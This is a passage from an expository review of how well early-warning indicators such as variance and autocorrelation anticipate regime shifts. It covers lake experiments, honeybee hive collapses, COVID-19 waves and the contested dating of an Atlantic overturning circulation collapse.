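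The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory is the whole-lake experiment in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*. The lake began with 39 adult largemouth bass, and Carpenter and colleagues added 42 more over two summers. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young. Small fish that eat animal plankton dwindled, and larger water fleas became dominant. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, a proxy for algae, every five minutes, and the team calculated variance and the restoring rate from the previous 28 days of daily values.

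Variance was well above the neighbouring lake's for most of 2009 and early 2010. The estimated restoring rate was close to zero for most of July 2009 and again until late July 2010. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton and chlorophyll. Part of the extra variance may have come from the cycles of algae and their grazers that Carpenter and colleagues had expected during the change, though they say they don't know the exact mechanism. Weather alone can't explain the difference in variance, because both lakes had the same weather.

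Carpenter and colleagues describe their conditions as ideal for detecting a warning. They did not test whether acting on the signals could have reversed the shift. Carpenter said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that detecting such warnings requires intense, continuous monitoring, which may be impractical for many ecosystems.

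*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* describes six later whole-lake experiments that used fertiliser instead of fish. Five of them led to a bloom. In all but one case, at least one indicator gave a warning before the peak, between 1 and 61 days ahead. Counting a warning from any indicator as a success makes success more likely, and a single lake-year without a bloom is not enough to estimate the false-alarm rate.

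### Retests on monitored lakes

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes consider shallow lakes the ecosystems in which theory most strongly predicts critical slowing down, so ordinary lake monitoring should be a favourable test. Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, examined five well-studied lakes with known shifts. They chose 14 variables that ecologists had linked to those shifts, such as water clarity and the abundance of particular plankton. Two variables had shifted twice, which gave 16 records, and the team computed four indicators on each:

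| Indicator | Records with the expected trend (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 10 |
| Ratio of slow to fast fluctuations | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 9 |
| Skewness | 7 |

The trend went in the expected direction in 36 of 64 cases, compared with an average of 32 for coin tosses. At least one indicator gave a warning in 14 of the 16 records, while four independent coin tosses per record would give a warning in 15 on average. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in only five records. When the team repeated the analysis with different window lengths, only three of the 64 trends were statistically significant for more than half of the lengths.

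In Lake Veluwe, one of the five lakes, Gsell and colleagues tested four indicators on measurements of how strongly particles other than algae blocked the light before the water cleared in 1995. All four moved in the wrong direction.

They also shortened each record year by year to find out how early a warning would have appeared. Some indicators had the right trend more than ten years ahead. In 17 cases, though, the trend was already there in the shortest record they tested, which was three years long, so it can't show when the danger began.

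Gsell and colleagues had no control lakes, so they could not measure false alarms in real records without a regime shift. Marten Scheffer's 2009 review had popularised early-warning signals, but after Gsell and colleagues' results came out, the Wageningen University magazine Resource (2017) reported that he now spoke of "resilience indicators" instead.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues supplied the missing null series in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), which covers plankton in nine lakes. They first checked which abrupt changes looked like a jump between two stable states. To qualify, plankton density had to jump both over time and when plotted against temperature and nutrients, cluster around two separate values, and show signs of hysteresis. They examined the algae and the animal plankton of each lake separately, and only four of the 18 cases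 qualified. In Lake Washington, only the algae did. This left 44 records that ended in such a transition and 242 that did not, including some from lakes that had changed abruptly in another way.

The team chose whichever methods of removing trends and seasons worked best on the lakes with transitions, so these results are a best case. Indicators calculated in moving windows were right about half the time on monthly data, and single-variable ones were right only 29% of the time on yearly data. Methods that compare each new value with the whole record so far were right 57% of the time on monthly data and 67% on yearly data, or 59% and 71% when they combined several plankton groups. The uncertainty ranges of these last four figures all included 50%.

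They also tested EWSNet, which had classified 99% of simulations correctly when Deb and colleagues introduced it. Three of its five creators took part in the retest. It was correct about 41% of the time on the lake data, and its errors depended on whether its training data had been rescaled. The table compares it with the best all-round indicator, an eigenvalue calculated from several plankton groups together.

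| Method | Data | Transitions detected | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% | −6 points |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% | −11 points |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% | 5 points |
| Best indicator | Monthly | 62% | 51% | 11 points |
| Best indicator | Yearly | 70% | 48% | 22 points |

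One version of EWSNet gave warnings for nearly every lake and the other for hardly any, so neither did much to tell the two groups of lakes apart. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues suggest that training the network further on data resembling each lake might help. Some failures may also have occurred because they classified each lake's algae or animal plankton as a whole but computed single-variable indicators on separate groups of species, some of which may not slow down even when the community does.

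### Ten beehives

In November 2026, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, followed one kind of collapse from theory to field data. They started with a model of a honeybee colony that has H bees working in the hive and F foragers:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{LN}{w+N} - q, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = q - mF, \qquad q = \left(\alpha - \frac{\sigma F}{N}\right)H$$

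N is the colony's total size, H + F. The first term is the supply of new bees. It approaches the queen's laying rate L in a large colony, and w sets how large the colony must be. q is the number of hive bees that become foragers per unit of time. Each hive bee makes this change at a rate of at most α, and σ reduces that rate when there are already many foragers. The control parameter is m, the foragers' death rate. As m rises, the healthy colony shrinks until it reaches zero at a transcritical bifurcation. Two more detailed models, one with food supplies and one with extra deaths among young bees, have the same bifurcation. Theory therefore predicts critical slowing down before a colony dies out.

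The team then added white noise to the first model and simulated it for 10,000 days, taking readings at intervals between 0.1 and 200 days. When readings were less than 100 days apart, the rises in variance and autocorrelation became statistically significant after about 1,600 days. In one-year simulations, no sampling rate produced a lasting significant rise, so more frequent readings could not make up for the short record, as expected. Real colonies infested with the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* can collapse within one or two years, which is less than the 1,600 days the signals needed.

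The field data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed. The other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes, and the team calculated the indicators using only past data. They repeated the analysis with daily averages:

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
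| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | – | 0.48 |
| Slope of the power spectrum | – | 0.50 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that later failed, but they also rose in healthy hives. A falling mean temperature was the best predictor, though its result could easily be due to chance. With five hives in each group and one score per hive, the AUC of an uninformative predictor would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19, and every AUC in the table is within one standard deviation of 0.5.

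Proverbio and colleagues also set an alarm level for the trend in mean temperature in the same ten hives. With 20-minute readings, the alarm went off in all ten, at a median date of 20 September in the hives that collapsed and 23 September in those that survived. With daily averages, it went off in all five hives that survived but only three of the five that collapsed. This alarm would be of little help to beekeepers because it doesn't show which hives need treatment, though the researchers suggest that an imperfect warning some weeks ahead could still be useful.

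Part of the problem is that bees regulate their hive's temperature, keeping it near 35 °C in summer. In some hives the temperature stayed level while the colony shrank, and in others it fell while the colony held steady or grew. The fluctuations were also strongly autocorrelated throughout, which left little room for autocorrelation to rise. Mite infestations may also kill bees too quickly for the theory to apply. Proverbio and colleagues also blame the type of bifurcation, arguing that transcritical bifurcations can give weaker signals than folds. This is less convincing, because with constant noise, variance rises more steeply before a transcritical bifurcation than before a fold.

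### The second wave of COVID-19

Epidemics have a well-defined threshold at R = 1, where the reproduction number R is the average number of people each infected person infects. Imported cases cause only small outbreaks while R is below 1, but the epidemic grows once R exceeds 1. The crossing is a transcritical bifurcation, so indicators should rise as R climbs towards 1.

Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, tested ten indicators on daily case counts from 27 European countries in 2020. Theory predicted that nine of the ten would rise before the second wave. Of the 270 trends, 22 were significant rises and 61 were significant falls.

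In simulations, Dablander and colleagues traced the falls to the first wave, which had not died out before R began to climb again, so the indicators mostly reflected its decline. In their model, people incubate the virus for 5.2 days on average and are infectious for 10. With R at 0.5, infections halve about every 18 days, so roughly 15% of the first wave's infections remain after 50 days and only about 0.05% after 200. When they held R at 0.5 for 200 days, variance and autocorrelation both rose before the next wave, but when they held it there for 50 days, both fell at first and only variance recovered, slightly, before the next wave.

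O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, got more favourable results from 24 countries. On average, their indicators missed 62% of first waves, 27% of second waves and 22% of third waves. The best indicator combined variance, autocorrelation and skewness. On average, its warning came 14.6 days early for the first wave and 13.2 days early for the second, but 5 days late for the third.

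These warnings may not reflect critical slowing down. O'Brien and Clements did not remove the trend from the case counts, so the early growth of a wave would raise the variance by itself. They acknowledge that R was above 1 from the start of the first wave, so it didn't approach a threshold gradually, yet their indicators still gave some warnings. Detecting early growth can be useful to health officials, but the indicators should then be compared with a simple rule based on rising cases. False alarms are another gap in this literature. *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* notes that one study reported warnings before the first wave in seven of nine countries but gave no lead time or false-alarm rate.

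### What separates the successes from the failures

Indicators can fail even when readings are frequent, as they did with the hive sensors, which took 72 readings a day. Gsell and colleagues found no link between an indicator's success and the sampling interval, the length of the record, the size of the shift or its ecological cause. However, they had only 16 records, so they could have detected only a strong link.

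A clearer difference is that in the successful experiments, researchers controlled how the system approached its threshold. Carpenter and colleagues added bass over two summers, which is slow compared with the days plankton take to respond. Bury and colleagues tested their classifier on a heated air duct, which was also a controlled system. By contrast, conditions leading up to the second wave of COVID-19 changed before the epidemic had settled. Most of the lakes that O'Brien, Deb and colleagues examined may not have had the right kind of threshold.

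The choice of variable also matters. Carpenter and colleagues already had a model of their lake that predicted warning signals in chlorophyll. Hive temperature was easy to measure but only loosely tied to colony size. Gsell and colleagues chose their variables with expert knowledge and still got poor results, so understanding the system isn't enough if the readings are monthly averages for organisms that reproduce within days.

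Control systems gave the best evidence of which signals were real. The neighbouring lake had no comparable rise in variance, so weather was an unlikely cause of the signal in the lake with added bass. The healthy hives had much the same trends as the hives that later collapsed, so the apparent warning wasn't specific to collapse. If the study had covered only the five infested hives, it could have counted as another positive result.

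Dakos and colleagues see a less demanding use for the indicators: ranking similar ecosystems by how well they recover, so that managers know which to protect first. This doesn't require a forecast, so missed transitions and false alarms matter less. But the comparison has to account for differences in disturbance, because a lake exposed to stronger winds may have a higher variance than a sheltered one even if both recover equally fast.

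## The Atlantic overturning circulation as a test of the methods

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface and cold water back south at depth. In the far north, cooling and salt make the water dense enough to sink. If rain or meltwater dilutes the northern Atlantic, less water sinks and the circulation slows. Less salt then arrives from the south, which weakens the sinking further. In many models, this feedback gives the circulation a threshold beyond which only a much weaker state remains. According to *Atlantic overturning*, it is unclear whether the real circulation can flip this way.

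Direct measurements can't settle the question yet, because continuous monitoring began only in 2004 and *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites an estimate that detecting even a decline takes at least 29 to 67 years of data. For a longer record, researchers use sea-surface temperature in the subpolar gyre, a rotating current system south of Greenland. A weaker circulation brings less heat there, so the region should cool relative to the rest of the ocean. These temperature records go back about 150 years, which is still short. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014), variance and autocorrelation gave up to 250 years' warning of a collapse forced in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

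### Signs of slowing in temperature and salinity

Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, looked for slower recovery from disturbances in eight proxies for the circulation, four based on temperatures since 1870 and four on salinity since 1900. In sliding windows of 70 years, Boers regressed each year's change on the current value, using generalised least squares to allow for changing noise. The coefficient is −1 if a disturbance vanishes within a year and 0 if it doesn't fade at all. Over the last century it rose almost steadily from near −1 to near 0, a statistically significant increase for all eight proxies. Boers concluded that the circulation may have lost nearly all its stability.

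The 150-year record contains only two non-overlapping windows of that length, which leaves little to compare. The significance test was also too lenient, because Boers randomised the series of restoring rates instead of the original temperatures. *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints*, which Boers co-wrote, corrected the test and applied it to many versions of three temperature datasets, each version reflecting plausible errors in the data. The trend was significant at the 5% level in 86% of the versions of one dataset, 65% of another and 51% of the third. At the 10% level, it was significant in at least 84% of the versions of every dataset. This is decent evidence of slowing, though weaker than the 2021 results suggested.

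Variance did worse, with no overall trend in these datasets, probably because averaging more and more measurements reduced it until the 1950s. In the salinity data, the way the compilers filled gaps could explain an apparent rise in variance across the whole Atlantic. When a month had no observations, they carried over 90% of the previous month's departure from normal. Once the team built the same procedure into their surrogate series, no region had a significant rise in variance, but the significant trends in the restoring rate remained.

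The stricter test reduced the area of significant slowing from the whole North Atlantic to smaller patches, mostly along the path of the warm current. The team think this strengthens the link to the overturning circulation, but they acknowledge that no study has shown that slowing in these patches means the whole circulation is losing stability. The subpolar gyre may have its own threshold.

### A date for the collapse

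In 2023 Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen went further and estimated when the circulation would reach its threshold. Their proxy is the monthly temperature of the subpolar gyre from 1870 to 2020, minus twice the global average to allow for faster warming in the north. They fitted the noisy fold equation from the earlier examples, with two constants added:

$$dX = -\left[A(X-m)^2 + L\right]dt + s\,dW$$

Here A sets the speed of the dynamics, and m is the level of the proxy X at which the stable state disappears. The control parameter L stays constant until some year and then rises linearly to zero. The model does not specify what L is physically, so fitting it does not require a long record of freshwater input.

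The Ditlevsens estimated the date in two ways. The first used the variance and autocorrelation in 55-year windows to estimate L, up to a constant factor, and extended its trend to zero. It put the start of the change at 1924 and the threshold at 2057. The second maximised the likelihood of the whole record and put the threshold at 2065. They then simulated 1,000 records from the fitted model and estimated the date again from each, which gave a 95% interval of 2037 to 2109. Their preprint had given a range of 2034 to 2128, and Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* reported 2025 to 2095.

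The interval allows for chance fluctuations within the fitted model, but not for errors in the model, the proxy or the data. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen tested one such choice themselves, the amount of global warming to subtract:

| Global average subtracted | Estimated date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Twice | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

They subtracted twice the global average because this best matched a separate estimate of the circulation for 1957 to 2004. Subtracting it once, as earlier researchers had done, moves the estimated threshold 58 years later.

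A fairly small change in the data would also move the date. In the fitted model, the variance in a 55-year window ending in 2020 should be about 47% higher than before 1924. If errors in the early data accounted for half of that rise, the same model would give a threshold date in the late 2120s.

### Objections and replies

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argue that such errors are likely. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used the HadISST1 dataset, whose compilers filled gaps with values pulled towards the average. The early decades have the most gaps, so their variance is too low, and it rises artificially as coverage improves. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the likelihood method to another dataset, the estimated date moved past the year 3000. When they also tried other proxies, some dates fell after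 4700, and some analyses found no threshold.

The proxy is doubtful because winds and other atmospheric changes also affect the subpolar gyre. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Likely accelerated weakening of Atlantic overturning circulation emerges in optimal salinity fingerprint*, found signs of faster weakening since the 1980s in South Atlantic salinity but not in the subpolar temperatures. The fitted model may also describe the wrong fluctuations. Its disturbances initially fade in about four months, whereas the circulation in climate models varies most over 5 to 100 years, as Ben-Yami and colleagues point out. The fitted model doesn't match Boers's result well either. An ordinary regression coefficient calculated from its yearly averages would have risen only from about −0.8 to −0.6 by 2020, far short of zero.

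Ben-Yami and colleagues also object to the assumed fold equation, which is guaranteed to hold only near a threshold. When they applied the likelihood method to a two-variable model of the circulation that does have a fold, it predicted tipping dates that were too early. The fit did about as well on the standard check as it had for the real Atlantic, so passing that check is weak evidence that the equation is right. They also simulated a system with a drifting average and increasingly correlated noise but no threshold, and the method still gave a tipping date every time.

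Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had anticipated some of this. They showed that in simulations with several climate models where conditions change slowly, the circulation weakens along the square-root curve expected for a fold, even far from the threshold. This supports the equation, but two systems with the same steady states can recover from disturbances at different speeds. The dating method depends on the recovery speed. They also noted that the logarithm of atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen almost linearly, as the model assumes for L. Ben-Yami and colleagues answer that this would continue only in an extreme emissions scenario, and that air pollution has probably slowed the weakening in recent decades.

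The critics still accept the evidence of slowing. They argue that it holds despite the uncertainties in the data, but that those uncertainties allow estimates of the tipping date to range from 2050 to never. Boers also accepted the loss of stability but rejected the date in comments to Science Media Centre Spain (2023). Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer at Potsdam, was more favourable, telling the same outlet that the study added to evidence that the threshold is much closer than scientists had thought a few years earlier.

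A second group (Smolders, 2024) estimated a collapse between 2037 and 2064, using salinity near the southern edge of the Atlantic, the region that gave the best warning in one simulated collapse. The agreement with the Ditlevsens' date is weak support, because the choice of region depends on a single climate model. The abstract of the journal version, *Optimal Observation Locations for Early Warning* (Smolders, van Westen and Dijkstra, 2025), presents the work as a guide to monitoring and gives no calendar date. *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, April 2026) again argued against the Ditlevsens' method.

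### Climate models that show little slowing

If the circulation has been losing stability for a century, the same loss should appear in climate models run under historical conditions. Boers checked 15 such models. The restoring rate of the circulation itself weakened significantly in six, and that of the temperature proxy in three. These counts are higher than chance would produce, but the two rates never both weakened significantly in the same model.

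Boers's explanation is that the models are too stable, probably because they misrepresent how the circulation moves fresh water out of the Atlantic. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) also concludes that the real circulation is less stable than the simulated one. It reports slowing in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both observations and models, but the models match the observed signal only at levels of warming above the Paris Agreement goal. An exaggerated observed signal would produce the same mismatch, so the comparison alone can't show whether the models or the observed signal is wrong.

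### A classifier trained on simulated collapses

*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to avoid relying on the short record. The model tracks salinity in two parts of the Atlantic, with settings calibrated to a detailed climate model. When freshwater input increased over 10,000 years, the circulation collapsed at 0.53 million cubic metres per second without noise and at 0.43 on average with noise. When the input instead rose to 0.39 in 200 years, 21% of 20,000 runs collapsed.

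To train the classifier, Zhang and colleagues raised the input to 0.42 over 800 years and held it there. They took 50,000 runs that collapsed and 50,000 that didn't, and gave the network 200-year windows of circulation strength from the last 400 years before each collapse. They assigned random end dates to the runs that didn't collapse. At a lead time of 200 years, the two groups overlapped almost completely but differed slightly in kurtosis, the heaviness of their tails. The network apparently learned to use such differences.

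At lead times of 150 and 200 years, the network predicted collapse better than the strength of the circulation alone, while variance and autocorrelation had no skill. About 100 years before a collapse, its predicted probabilities of collapse rose above the 99% range for surviving runs.

The failure of variance and autocorrelation is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Both groups had the same freshwater input, so both had lost about the same amount of stability, which is what variance and autocorrelation measure. Chance decided which runs collapsed. The network had to identify those runs, and it may have done so partly by recognising excursions that had already begun.

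The network would be difficult to use on the real Atlantic because it needs 200 years of data on circulation strength, and direct measurements cover only about two decades. To remove the trend, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average of the surviving runs, but the real ocean has only one run. The network was also less accurate when fresh water increased quickly, although training on many scenarios helped. They didn't apply the network to observations, and they suggest testing the approach on more detailed models.

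### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how close the threshold is. One study subjected 34 climate models to extreme greenhouse-gas and freshwater forcing. The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber told Science Media Centre Spain that the circulation weakened in every model but did not collapse in any. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, published in June 2026, notes that recent work has found new mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation, but also that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has become less confident in ruling out an abrupt collapse this century.

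Other researchers look for physical signs instead of statistical ones. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* and found that the fresh water carried by the circulation across the Atlantic's southern boundary reached a minimum beforehand. Estimates for the present ocean suggest that this transport is heading towards a minimum. Variance and autocorrelation, by contrast, gave different results depending on which years the team analysed. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) used a finer ocean model in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* and found that the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites show a gradual northward drift since 1993. This is indirect evidence that the circulation is weakening, but a weakening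 circulation isn't necessarily near a threshold.

*Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic*, published in October 2025, uses longer records from bivalve shells and finds two periods of declining stability. If the subpolar ocean was already losing stability early in the last century, the years before 1924 may be a poor baseline for the Ditlevsens' fold model.

Boers, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements* (*Nature Geoscience*) that the circulation has moved towards a critical transition over the last century, but that nobody can reliably predict when the transition would happen. They add that slowing in one part of the climate can show up in another part that has no threshold, which would cause a false alarm. Ben-Yami and Morr are co-authors, so the review isn't independent support for the earlier papers.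 Lohmann, writing in September 2026, questions the more basic assumption that collapses in climate models are lasting shifts between two stable states, because some may be temporary responses.
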